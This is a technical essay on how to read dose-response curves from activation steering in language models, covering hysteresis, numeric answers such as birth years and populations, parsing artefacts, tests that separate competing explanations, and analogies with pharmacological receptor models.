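Many physical systems with two competing stable states, such as magnets, switch between them at a higher dose when the dose is rising than when it is falling. Between those two doses, the state depends on the system's history, which is called hysteresis.

A single forward pass (one run of the network from input to next-token probabilities) can't show hysteresis, even if the layers form basins and the features suppress each other. Its output depends only on the text, the push and the weights, and nothing carries over from the run at the previous dose. If a researcher raises the dose from 0 to 10 and lowers it again, the model gives the same probabilities at each dose both times, apart from rounding errors.

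The situation changes when the model reads its own output. Suppose it chooses a language for each new sentence, and the sentence before it counts for 2 in the log-odds:

log-odds of Chinese = −4 + 2α + 2s

Here s is 1 if the previous sentence was in Chinese and −1 if it was in English. Under greedy decoding, a text that starts in English switches to Chinese when α rises above 3, but a text already in Chinese switches back only when α falls below 1. At α = 2, the model continues in the language of the previous sentence. A researcher who begins a new English text at every dose would find the threshold at 3 but miss the one at 1.

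*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) found this kind of dependence on the starting point in a real model, though with an unusual form of feedback. Jones gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct a fixed prompt followed by one input vector. At each step, the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the model's latest output probabilities, replaced that input vector, so the context never grew. Throughout, Jones steered the model along a direction computed from philosophical and neutral sentences.

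At a dose of 6.4% of a typical activation's length and a temperature of about 0.7, the loop settled into one of two repeating cycles, depending on the starting vector. The most probable tokens spelled out "The existence" over and over in one cycle and "is it is it" in the other. The model, steering vector, dose and temperature were the same in both cases. At a nearby setting, Jones proved with computer-checked bounds on rounding error that both cycles exist and attract nearby states. In a map of 49,152 combinations of dose and temperature, two families of cycles coexisted at about 20% of the points. Jones found this overlap by following each cycle across the map, starting every run from the final state of the run at a neighbouring point. Runs from a fixed starting point had shown only one family at a time.

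Jones also traced two six-token loops along an S-shaped curve. One loop disappears when the dose rises to α = 0.072992, and the other exists down to α = 0.072793. If the model moved to the second loop when the first disappeared, we would expect it to stay there as the dose fell back below 0.072992, which would be hysteresis. The two doses differ by only 0.02% of an activation's length, so an ordinary sweep would miss the range between them.

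This shows that feedback can make the effect of a dose depend on history, but not how often that happens in ordinary text. When a model generates text, it feeds back one chosen token at a time and the context keeps growing, so it never returns to exactly the same state. Hysteresis in generated text also wouldn't be evidence of suppression between features, because in the example with two languages everything adds linearly to the log-odds and the dependence on history comes from the text.

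### Averaging and winning in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have asked a similar question about how the brain reads competing signals. Neurons in area MT of the visual cortex respond to motion, each with a preferred direction. Nichols and Newsome (2002) electrically stimulated small groups of these neurons while monkeys watched moving dots. The monkeys then reported the direction of motion by looking at any point on a ring, so they could choose a direction between the dots' direction and the one the stimulated neurons preferred. If the dots move towards 0° and the stimulated neurons prefer 90°, averaging two equally strong signals gives 45°, while a winner-take-all rule gives either 0° or 90°.

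The experiment found evidence of both. Signals for widely different directions could combine, much as in averaging, but signals for nearly opposite directions seemed to compete until one won. The stimulation affected the monkeys' answers even when the dots' motion was very clear.

Liu and Wang (2008), in *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment*, simulated a circuit of 2,048 excitatory and 512 inhibitory neurons that averaged two directions when they were close together and selected one when they were far apart. The neurons repeatedly excite and inhibit each other, which has no direct counterpart in a single forward pass of a language model. But the result is still a reason not to assume that a model must always blend a steered value with the one in its prompt, or must always choose between them.

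At intermediate angles, the simulated network averaged the two directions on some trials and settled on one of them on others. The mean answer over many trials could lie between the two directions either way, so averaging can be distinguished from settling on one direction only by looking at the individual answers.

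## Numeric outputs and plausible value ranges

Ages, years and populations can have implausible values, such as an age of 300. The directions that the monkeys reported in the motion experiment lie on a ring, so they have no largest value. Under the range clamping explanation, strengthening the push eventually stops changing a numeric answer because the model keeps the answer within plausible values. Heinzerling and Inui's experiments on birth years and populations are the natural place to look for range clamping, because their results contain both jumps and ceilings.

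### Pushing birth years and populations

Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 13B for the values of six numeric properties, including birth year, population, elevation and longitude, using 1,000 well-known entities for each property. They recorded the activation at the last token of the entity's name, about 30% of the way through the network. They then used partial least squares (PLS) regression to find directions in these activations that predicted the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. With seven directions, the regression predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. The best R² was 0.79 for populations and 0.43 for elevations.

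They then pushed the activations of 100 other entities along one direction at a time, using 80 doses that spanned the training entities' range of positions along that direction. They applied each push at five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the name.

The table shows some of the answers for Karl Popper and for the German town of Zittau, with doses as fractions of the maximum.

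| Dose | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper, direction 1 | 1815 | 1882 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1932 | 1932 | 1941 | 1941 |
| Popper, direction 2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1930 | 1955 | 1955 | 1955 |
| Popper, direction 4 | 1858 | 1887 | 1902 | 1902 | 1934 | 1958 | 1958 | 1984 | 1980 |
| Popper, direction 5 | 1880 | 1882 | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 | 1957 | 1968 | 2012 | 2012 |
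| Zittau, direction 1 | 12,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 10 million | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 7.5 billion | 7.5 billion | 7.5 billion |

Along direction 5, the model's answer for Popper's birth year rises through 1929, 1957 and 1968 and stops at 2012. Its answer for Zittau's population reaches 1.3 billion by the second step and stays at 7.5 billion throughout the upper half of the sweep.

Heinzerling and Inui scored each sweep with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently a larger dose comes with a larger answer. The average correlation was 0.90 for the year someone started working, 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude, which wraps around at 180°. Elevation was the hardest property to predict from the activations but one of the easiest to steer, so probe accuracy did not reliably indicate how well a property could be steered.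 A follow-up, *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024), reports that shifting activations along PLS directions also flipped answers to numeric comparisons, although for latitude these directions did little better than random ones.

### How a staircase scores 0.98

A rank correlation ignores the size of each change, so it says very little about the shape of the curve. If the answer takes k values in increasing order, each over an equally wide range of doses, the correlation is approximately

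ρ = √(1 − 1/k²)

With five values, this gives 0.98. With two values, which means a single flip halfway through the sweep, it gives 0.87.

Popper's direction 5 also scored 0.98. Over the 21 doses that the paper prints, the model gave only eight different years, and they never reversed direction. The score is below 1 only because some doses gave the same year. Direction 2 scored 0.87, above the average for birth years, although the answer stayed at 1902 for every negative dose and the first two positive ones. The correlations are good evidence that the directions affect the answer in the right order, but they don't show whether the answer changes gradually or in a few large jumps.

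Plots of average answers don't help much either, particularly for populations. If the model's answer for one town out of 100 jumps to 7.5 billion, the average rises by about 75 million.

### Where the answers stop

Two results count strongly against clamping by entity, in which the model would keep each answer within limits that suit the entity. Its population estimate for Zittau stopped at roughly the population of the Earth, when such limits should have stopped it at the size of a large town. It also gave 2012 as the birth year of a philosopher who died in 1994, although that year is possible for other people.

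A limit for the property as a whole would fit better, since 7.5 billion is about the largest population anyone writes about. But a limit can only explain a plateau at the limit, and the model also gave 1.3 billion, far below any global maximum, at three successive printed doses. China once had a population of 1.3 billion, which fits Heinzerling and Inui's suggestion that common numerals cause some of the plateaus.

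The birth years provide another argument against a limit for the property. If a later component cut off implausible years, the output should level off at the same year along every direction. With the same entity and question, it levels off at 1941, 1955 and 2012 along directions 1, 2 and 5, and at 1929 along direction 6. Different directions could carry different information about a person's era, and some may be too weak to reach the limit. But then the plateau at 1955 needs another explanation, which might also explain the one at 2012.

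The sweep was also a weak test of clamping for birth years. Its largest dose corresponds to the most extreme people in the training sample, so even a model with no limits would have little reason to answer 2150. (If the pushes at the five layers add up, the total may go somewhat beyond the natural range.)

Along direction 4, the answer changed from 1980 to 1984 and back to 1980, which shows that the logits were not all linear in the dose. Llama 2 writes years digit by digit, so after "198" it chooses a single token. If the logits for that choice were linear in the dose, the answer could change in several steps but could not return to an earlier value.

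### Three ways to get a ceiling

Range clamping can have at least three causes. The representation may be compressed, so that large values lie close together. A later component may read the representation but cap the value at some limit. Or the model may have no limit, only a strong tendency to write numerals common in its training text.

This comparison assumes that each unit of dose multiplies a town's represented population by ten. The last row also assumes that the model writes whichever of four common figures is closest to that population on a logarithmic scale: 40,000, 10 million, 1.3 billion or 7.5 billion.

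| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed code, no limit | 40,000 | 400,000 | 4 million | 40 million | 400 million | 4 billion | 40 billion |
| Limit for towns | 40,000 | 400,000 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Limit for all populations | 40,000 | 400,000 | 4 million | 40 million | 400 million | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| Common figures only | 40,000 | 40,000 | 10 million | 10 million | 1.3 billion | 7.5 billion | 7.5 billion |

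The last row looks most like Zittau. It has a ceiling only because the list contains no larger figure.

If the position along a direction grows with the logarithm of the population, as in the compressed code in the first row, equal pushes multiply the answer by equal factors. In ordinary units, the answer therefore rises faster and faster as the upward push grows, and levels off only under a downward push, where each step removes a smaller amount. The Zittau result partly fits this pattern. The full upward push multiplied the answer by 187,500, while the full downward push removed only 28,000 people. But the two sides are very unequal even on a logarithmic scale, because the downward push divided the answer by just 3.3.

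A plateau can be wider because its number is common, even if no component of the model saturates. If one number is 20 times as common as its neighbours, and the model's scores fully reflect this, it starts with an advantage of about 3 in log-odds. If the push changes the log-odds between neighbouring numbers by 2 per unit of dose, the common number remains the most likely output for an extra 1.5 units on each side.

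### Logarithmic number codes

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured how strongly several models compress numbers. They placed the activations for numbers close to successive powers of ten on a line and fitted β, the ratio between each gap on the line and the gap before it. If β is 1, every tenfold increase takes up the same distance, as on a logarithmic scale. With principal component analysis, which finds the line from the activations alone, β was 1.05 in Mistral-7B, 0.83 in Llama-2-7B and 0.54 in Pythia-2.8B.

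If β is below 1, the gaps between successive powers of ten shrink so fast that the whole number line has a finite length, unlike in an ordinary logarithmic code. At a β of 0.83, all the gaps together would be about six times as long as the first one, and at 0.54 about twice as long. A push past the end of the line would not correspond to any number, so the answer might well stay at the largest number the model represents. This is the strongest argument for a ceiling caused by compression, but it extrapolates from a curve fitted to a few groups of numbers.

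Part of the apparent number line may also reflect how many tokens a number takes up. In Pythia, random letter strings sorted by length gave almost the same β (0.53) as numbers did, and their order was nearly as consistent.

With PLS, the compression disappeared or became much weaker, and β for Llama-2-7B rose to 2.62. AlQuabeh and colleagues explain that PLS chooses its line to match the actual values, so it tends to spread the large numbers back out. Heinzerling and Inui found their directions with PLS, so a fit that looks linear in their results would not rule out a compressed representation.

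The evidence is weaker for real facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, birth years were fairly well ordered (a rank correlation of 0.84) and populations less so (0.63), which AlQuabeh and colleagues considered too low to interpret β. A logarithmic code would hardly matter for birth years anyway, because the distance from 1900 to 2000 on a logarithmic scale is only 5% shorter than the distance from 1800 to 1900. Such a code therefore can't explain why Popper's answer stays at 1955 or 2012.

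Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared the distances between the activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, rather than placing the numbers on a single line. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in these distances, compared with 14% to 32% for differences between the numbers themselves. The logarithm also fit better in Mistral and Qwen models, and the number of digits explained much less than the logarithm did.

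The compressed code didn't always affect behaviour. Cacioli pushed activations along a size direction while the models judged which of two quantities, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", was larger. At layer 5 of Llama, the effect was about four times that of a random push and changed steadily with the dose. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times as large as a random push's, and the curve was flat. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports a similar contrast: pushing along a direction connected with the number of digits changed the model's confidence by 0.621 at layer 5 but by only 0.018 at layer 16. Someone who steered only at the later layers could mistake the flat curve for a limit on the effect, when the rest of the network may not use that direction.

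Notation also complicates the interpretation of numeric outputs. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* found that a single probe could read the size of both ordinary numerals and scientific notation almost perfectly if its training data included both. A probe trained on one kind did much worse on the other, with an R² of 0.56 or 0.34 depending on which kind it was trained on. Zittau's answer switched notation, from "40,000" to "7.5 billion", so the same push may not mean the same thing before and after the switch. With number words, a single token can also change the answer by a factor of a thousand, as when "billion" replaces "million" after "7.5".

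### When the prompt states the range

If later components keep outputs within a plausible range, changing that range should change how the output responds to the same intervention. Huang and Liu (2026) come closest to testing this in *When Every Choice Is Correct*. They asked Qwen3 models to pick a whole number from a stated interval and changed the activation of a single neuron just before the answer.

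The models concentrate probability on a few numbers. For a number between 1 and 30, Qwen3-4B put 79% of the in-range probability on 17, and Qwen3-8B split almost all of it between 15 (53%) and 17 (47%).

Huang and Liu varied the dose in small steps for one wording of the request to Qwen3-4B. The log-odds between 17 and 15 changed gradually, but the written answer switched from 17 to 15 between 0.875 and 1.0 times their standard dose. They chose this wording after the fact because it was the only one of 18 where a push changed the most probable answer. In this wording, 17 led by only 0.39 in log-odds, while the median gap across the 18 wordings was 19.8. The standard dose moved the log-odds towards 15 for every wording, by 0.28 on average. At that rate, overcoming a lead of 19.8 would take about 70 times the standard dose. A researcher who looked only at the answers would see a very long plateau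 at 17, even though 17 is well inside the permitted range and no clamp is involved.

The stated interval affected how later layers processed the push. Across seven intervals, the direction of the neuron's direct contribution to the first digit hardly changed, but the direction of its total effect after the remaining layers did change. When the interval was 21 to 40, these layers reduced the effect from about 0.07 to 0.02. Holding the later MLP outputs fixed removed 60% to 85% of the difference between intervals, depending on the model.

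This is some evidence that the reader depends on the range, but it does not show clamping. Both 2 and 3 are valid first digits between 21 and 40, so a component that only blocked forbidden numbers would not have damped a shift between them. The experiment also provides little evidence about answers outside the interval. For 17 of the 18 wordings, the standard dose left the total probability of numbers from 1 to 30 almost unchanged, as clamping would predict, but the push was small and this neuron shifts preferences between particular numerals instead of making numbers larger. A stronger test would use a direction that represents numerical size and count the answers outside the interval.

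Experiments with years have the same gap. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses prompts with years from 1000 to 4000, replaces the part of the activation that should carry the year, and checks whether the model changes tense. Four-digit numbers that weren't dates also worked as replacements, with over 90% success at early layers. The years go far beyond any plausible date of birth, but tense is too coarse a measure to reveal a limit. Since 3000 and 4000 both require the future tense, the response would be flat between them even if the model represented both years perfectly.

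*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) found a nearly flat response within the plausible range. Amplifying about 40 features for each year from 2020 to 2024 shifted probabilities by only 0.002 to 0.011, while removing features had a much clearer effect. The paper attributes the weak response to amplification to the model storing the date redundantly, so amplifying some of the features isn't enough to override the rest. A limit on plausible years can't be the reason, because all five years are plausible.

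### Wagers, ratings and counts

Numbers that express a choice can be even harder to move. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied whether Gemma 3 4B bets differently after "paper" gains and losses, which are still open, than after "realized" ones, which have been settled. They used 756 pairs of prompts to compute a direction at layer 18 that separated the two cases well on new prompts. They then pushed the model's activations along this direction while it chose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs.

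| Dose | −50 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change in wager | 11.80 | 7.24 | 8.21 | 15.24 | 12.80 |
| Median change in wager | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean wager rose slightly whether the push was towards settled or open outcomes, so the response shows no sign of starting in the right direction and then reaching a limit. Walsh and Barkett suspect that defaults and anchor numbers largely determine the wager, and that the direction isn't connected to the part of the computation that sets it.

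When Walsh and Barkett asked the model to classify the same situations instead of wagering, steering did have a small effect. The model chose "realized" in 12.0% of cases at a dose of −100, 14.0% without steering and 19.8% at +100. Accuracy stayed near chance, and some of the prompts contained the instructions twice, so this is weak evidence that the direction controls even the classification. The comparison with wagers also isn't quite fair, because the classification was scored from token probabilities while the wagers were taken from the written answers, which can hide shifts in probability. The two tasks also used slightly different directions.

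Ratings computed from probabilities respond more visibly. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, asked eight models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9, and took the expected value over the ten digits as the rating. Moving from a negative to an equally large positive push raised the rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, depending on the state. The effect was significant and had the expected sign in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But in the two models where they also tried 20 random directions, only four of the eight effects were larger than all the random ones.

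Because each rating is an average over the digits 0 to 9, it can't exceed 9, even if the model would have written a higher number when free to choose any. The study tested only three doses, so it can't show whether the ratings approach that ceiling gradually.

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) studied counting in models that answer questions about images, using pictures of one to nine objects. They trained a probe with a separate direction for each count. When the model InternVL2-1B miscounted, they pushed its activation away from the direction for its own answer and towards the one for the correct count. On one set of images, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% at moderate doses. On another, it fell below its starting level once the dose reached about 45. Random directions didn't help at any dose and did more damage as the dose rose.

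The dose is measured in multiples of the activation's root mean square. InternVL2-1B's activations have 896 dimensions, so a dose of 45 adds a vector about 1.5 times as long as the activation. Text collapsed at close to this ratio in Liu's experiments with single neurons in language models, so the useful range more likely ends because of general damage than because of a limit on plausible counts.

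We wouldn't expect these pushes to keep producing larger counts, because each is directed at a particular number. Probes with a separate direction for each count did well, while a probe that read the count from a single line did poorly, especially in later layers. If the model treats counts as separate categories, pushing from 3 to 7 may skip 4, 5 and 6, as the straight path between two weekdays with separate directions skips the days in between.

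### Answers that no longer parse

Most of these experiments turn text into a number before plotting it, and this step can create a plateau by itself. In the wager study, about a quarter of the 648 prompts dropped out at each dose because they had no valid pair of answers to compare. Suppose a dose raises the wager on 60 of 100 prompts but also breaks the format of 25 of those 60 replies. Discarding the broken replies leaves 75 wagers, of which only 35 have changed, so the median change is zero.

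Walsh and Barkett therefore repeated the analysis on only the replies that contained exactly two integers, as the instructions required, and again found a median of zero. This check removes misread numbers but still leaves out the discarded replies. The failure rate also varied with the model that wrote the prompts. At a dose of −50, 106 of the 216 prompts written by one model led to replies in the wrong format, compared with 46 of 216 for another.

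A parser can also find a number where the model hasn't given an answer. Huang and Liu checked three replies that had reached the length limit before the model chose a number, and in two of them the parser had taken a number from the explanation. If the parser picks up a number the model repeats from the question, such as the upper limit of 30, the curve will level off exactly at the edge of the permitted range. A parser that ignores number words would record Zittau's rise from 40,000 to 7.5 billion as a fall to 7.5.

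*The Value Axis* (2026), which steers a model's stated confidence among other things, excludes any dose at which more than half of the output is degenerate. This keeps broken text from being mistaken for saturation. At the remaining doses, up to half of the replies may still be missing from an average, so a curve of numeric answers is much easier to interpret next to a second curve that shows the share of valid replies at each dose.

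## Experiments that separate the explanations

Even if every reply contains a valid number, a dose-response curve measures only the composition g(f(α)), where f is how a push of strength α changes some quantity inside the model and g is how a reader turns that quantity into a response. Many pairs of f and g produce the same curve.

Suppose the response is tanh(α), which starts at 0 and levels off at 1. The code may be linear, f(α) = α, with a reader that saturates, g(x) = tanh(x). Or the code may saturate, f(α) = tanh(α), with a linear reader, g(x) = x. Sweeping α can't separate these two cases, however fine the steps. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal inference in interpretability, uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available interventions can't tell apart. It compares them to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that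 look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

A second input to the reader can serve as the magnet. Suppose the prompt adds −1 to whatever reaches the reader.

| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either case, no contribution from the prompt | 0 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear code, saturating reader: tanh(α − 1) | −0.76 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Saturating code, linear reader: tanh(α) − 1 | −1.00 | −0.24 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

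At α = 2, the prediction is 0.76 if the reader saturates and −0.04 if the code saturates. In the first case, the prompt's contribution shifts the curve sideways and leaves the ceiling at 1. In the second, it lowers the whole curve, and no increase in dose can compensate.

In a real model we wouldn't know the size of the prompt's contribution, but we can still compare two prompts by measuring how much more dose one needs to give the same response as the other. With a linear code, this gap is the same at every response level. With the saturating code and a contribution of −0.2, the gap is 0.22 at a response of 0.2, 0.27 at 0.4 and 0.41 at 0.6. The gaps don't depend on g, provided that a larger input always gives a larger response, because equal responses then mean equal inputs to the reader. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues ran a similar test by varying the number of examples in the prompt,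 and found that one steering slope fit every case.

The comparison works only if the prompt's contribution enters after the step that saturates. If a single normalization step compresses the steering vector and the prompt's evidence together, the dose-response curve shifts horizontally even though the readout is linear.

### Eight tests and their predictions

For each main explanation, the table lists a test, the result we would expect if the explanation is right, and another possible cause of that result.

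| Test | Explanation | Expected result | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replot in log-odds between two tokens | Output stage | The bend becomes a straight line | A straight path read by a linear reader |
| Hold the norm fixed and plot against the angle | Normalization | The late plateau shrinks to a few degrees | Damage from very long activations |
| Record every later layer | Nonlinear layers | The bend sharpens from layer to layer | Later components that oppose the push |
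| Freeze the later MLPs | Nonlinear layers | The threshold disappears | Suppression or clamping inside those MLPs |
| Change the starting prompt | Output stage | The threshold moves in proportion to the starting log-odds | A rival feature that adds to the log-odds |
| Follow a curve through the average activations | Path geometry | Skipped values appear in order | Any cause of skipping, if the curve passes through the missing values |
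| Weaken a rival feature | Competition | The threshold comes earlier | Any loss of evidence for the old answer |
| Change the plausible range | Range clamping | The ceiling moves with the range | New starting odds for each number |

Some of the explanations overlap so much that no test in the table separates them. If a rival feature only adds a term to the log-odds, competition and the output stage are the same explanation. Starting log-odds of −4 could come from one feature that contributes −4, or from two that contribute +3 and −7. Removing a rival shows that it contributed to the total, but softmax or greedy decoding still produces the threshold.

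The path geometry and output stage explanations also overlap. If the reader is linear, the model skips a year because the straight path misses that year's point, which also means that the year's token never has the highest logit. Following the curve would bring the year back under either explanation.

Separating the remaining pairs of explanations takes more than one test. Freezing the MLPs removes a threshold whether the MLPs correct errors, suppress a rival or cap a number, so a researcher would also have to vary the rival and the range while the MLPs run normally. For numeric quantities, the hardest pair to separate is a compressed code and a reader that caps the value, because both can flatten the log-odds even when the norm is held fixed. One way to separate them is to compare the gaps in dose between prompts.

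Replotting and recording leave the model unchanged, but the other tests all change something besides their target. For example, rotating an activation by 60° at a fixed norm halves its component along the original direction, so a flip in the model's answer at that angle may reflect lost evidence for the old answer as much as new evidence for another. Rotating by the same angle towards random directions would show how much of the effect comes from the lost evidence.

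Frozen MLP outputs come from a different run than the activations around them. A simple check is to freeze them without any push and see whether the model still gives its original answer. If it doesn't, the threshold may be missing only because freezing broke the computation.

Weakening a rival feature can also weaken the steered one. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.3, subtracting 5 units of the rival direction lowers the activation's projection onto the steered direction by 1.5 units. Subtracting only the part of the rival direction that is orthogonal to the steered one avoids this.

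Changing the plausible range is the least controlled test because it usually requires changing the question. Asking for a tortoise's age instead of a person's also changes the words, the facts and the numbers that are common in such texts. One control would be a prompt that mentions a tortoise but still asks for the person's age.

### What pharmacologists do about the same problem

The term "dose-response curve" comes from pharmacology, where the problem also arises. A drug binds to receptors, and the cell then turns the signal from the occupied receptors into a response, such as a muscle contraction. Black and Leff (1983), in *Operational Models of Pharmacological Agonism*, describe the two steps together:

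E / E_max = τA / ((τ + 1)A + K)

A is the drug's concentration, and E_max is the largest response the tissue can give. K describes binding and is the concentration at which the drug occupies half of the receptors. The transducer ratio τ describes what happens after binding and is the total number of receptors divided by the number that must be occupied to give half of E_max.

A single dose-response curve can't separate the effects of binding and amplification. A drug with K = 100 and τ = 99 has the curve 0.99·A/(A + 1), and one with K = 1,000 and τ = 999 has the curve 0.999·A/(A + 1). The two curves never differ by more than one percentage point, although the first drug binds ten times as tightly. Buchwald (2019), in *A Receptor Model With Binding Affinity, Activation Efficacy, and Signal Amplification Parameters*, notes that response data alone determine only the ratio τ/K precisely.

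To test how much this matters in practice, Jakubík, Randáková and colleagues (2019), in *Applications and limitations of fitting of the operational model*, simulated one drug in five systems with values of τ from 0.1 to 1,000 and added 3% noise. Fitting only the curve with a true τ of 10 gave an estimate with a standard deviation of over 8 million. Fitting all five curves together, with the same K and E_max, gave an estimate of 10.6 with a standard deviation of 2.0. The extra curves helped because only one step differed between them.

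Furchgott (1966), in *The use of β-haloalkylamines in the differentiation of receptors*, introduced a way to get such curves from a single tissue. The experimenter permanently inactivates some of the receptors, so that a fraction q remains, and measures the curve again. As Buchwald explains, the method makes no assumption about the shape of the later steps, only that they stay the same. Equal responses before and after then imply equal numbers of occupied receptors:

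A / (A + K) = q · A′ / (A′ + K)

With a tenth of the receptors left, a drug with a K of 100 needs a dose of 91 to match its earlier response to a dose of 5, while a drug with a K of 1,000 needs only 52. The two drugs, whose curves were almost identical, are now easy to tell apart.

Inactivating some of a tissue's receptors may hardly change its maximum response, because many tissues have more receptors than they need. In the intestine of guinea pigs, histamine produces nearly its full effect when it occupies 2% of its receptors. *Methodical Challenges and a Possible Resolution in the Assessment of Receptor Reserve* points out that the larger this reserve is, the more receptors an experimenter has to inactivate before the maximum falls. A language model could have a similar reserve, so an ablation that leaves the maximum unchanged wouldn't show that the ablated neurons are irrelevant.

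The analogue of Furchgott's method would be to partially ablate the neurons that read the steered direction. Suppose steering at dose α changes their combined output by S(α). The researcher lets through only a fraction q of that change and finds the dose α′ that restores the response α produced before the ablation. If the rest of the network works as before, S(α) = q·S(α′). The table uses q = 0.5.

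| Dose with the full change | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching dose, linear readers | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Matching dose, saturating readers, S = α/(α + 4) | 2.7 | 8 | none |

If the matching dose is always double the original, the readers are linear over that range, and any plateau in the output must arise after them. If the matching dose rises to more than double the original at higher doses, the readers or something before them saturate.

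Unlike most pharmacologists, a researcher working on a language model can record S(α) directly. The researcher can use the recording to predict every matching dose in advance, and the ablation then tests whether the output depends on those neurons. A wrong prediction would suggest that the push also reaches the output by another route through the residual stream, or that self-repair by later components violates Furchgott's one assumption.

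### When a push works through parts the model doesn't use

A test can give a clear result and still reveal little about the model's ordinary behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input x. Its hidden units h₁, h₂ and h₃ have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + h₃, so only h₃ carries the input to the output.

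Replacing the x = 1 activation's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the component from x = 5 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as it would for an input of 5, but the change reaches the output through h₂, which is zero for every real input. A sweep can mislead in the same way. Adding α to h₂ raises the output by 2α, so the curve is straight even though the network's activations never vary along that direction.

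Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in sentences where the model has to choose between two names. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that would carry the order of the names. Swapping the activation's component along that direction reduced the model's lead for the correct name by 47% on average, while swapping the layer's entire activation slightly increased it. Part of the direction had no effect on the layer's output, because the layer's output matrix ignores it. When the researchers removed that part, the reduction fell from 47% to 14%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with reductions of 141% before and 128% after. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

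In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such results illusions. They show that h₃ also fails the check, even though it is the unit that carries the input. Keeping only the part of h₃'s direction that affects the output gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5 in the example. They also point out that the swap in GPT-2's MLP changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure.

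Their objection shows that the check can raise false alarms, so failing it isn't enough to dismiss a direction. But the objection doesn't show that a direction's control over an output is evidence that the model uses it. In the GPT-2 case, the comparison with the whole layer is more informative, because if the layer normally carried the order of the names, swapping its entire activation should have had at least some of the expected effect.

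Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example directly relevant to thresholds. Their small circuit has three ReLU units and classifies an input as A when the sum of the outputs is positive. Adding the average difference between the classes to an activation from class B switches the classification to A. For one of the two class B inputs, the only unit active after this addition is one that is inactive for every natural input of either class.

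Their example uses only the full difference, but we can calculate the rest of the curve. For that input, the normally silent unit switches on at two thirds of the full difference, and the sum starts to rise. The units that identify natural class A inputs switch on only at one and two times the full difference. A researcher would find a clear threshold and attribute it to the wrong unit. For the other class B input, the full difference works through a unit that natural class A inputs use, so averaging over the two inputs would combine the effects of both kinds of unit.

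Grant and colleagues also compared natural activations with those displaced by three common methods, including steering with a difference of averages. With each method, the displaced activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations are from each other. This divergence may not matter, since the next layer may be insensitive to it. But a displacement that looks harmless in one context can change the answer in another, so they recommend reporting the divergence and testing several contexts.

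Marking the range that natural activations cover along the steered direction helps when reading a dose-response curve, because a threshold inside that range is better evidence about ordinary behaviour than one far beyond it. However, an activation can be unnatural even when each of its coordinates is within its natural range. For example, if natural activations fill a disk of radius 1 centred at the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disk.

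Joshi and colleagues argue that if changing an activation makes a model refuse, the experiment shows that intervening there changes refusals under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the model's refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompts. Likewise, steering can show that a direction changes the stated birth year over a certain range of doses. To argue that the model uses the direction, one would also want evidence that natural differences along it predict the model's answers, and that removing those differences makes the answers worse.

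### Estimating a threshold

All these comparisons depend on locating the threshold accurately. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, estimated thresholds for hundreds of SAE features in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. For each feature, they recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points.

The researchers tested coefficients of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. If the response rises steadily, a recorded threshold of 5 means the real one is between 3 and 5, and a recorded threshold of 10 means it is between 5 and 10. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 88 features had a recorded threshold, and for 87 of them it was 2, 3 or 5. The researchers could partly predict the order of the thresholds from how closely a feature's direction resembled those of other features, but they could not predict the values. They attribute this failure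 to the coarse grid of coefficients.

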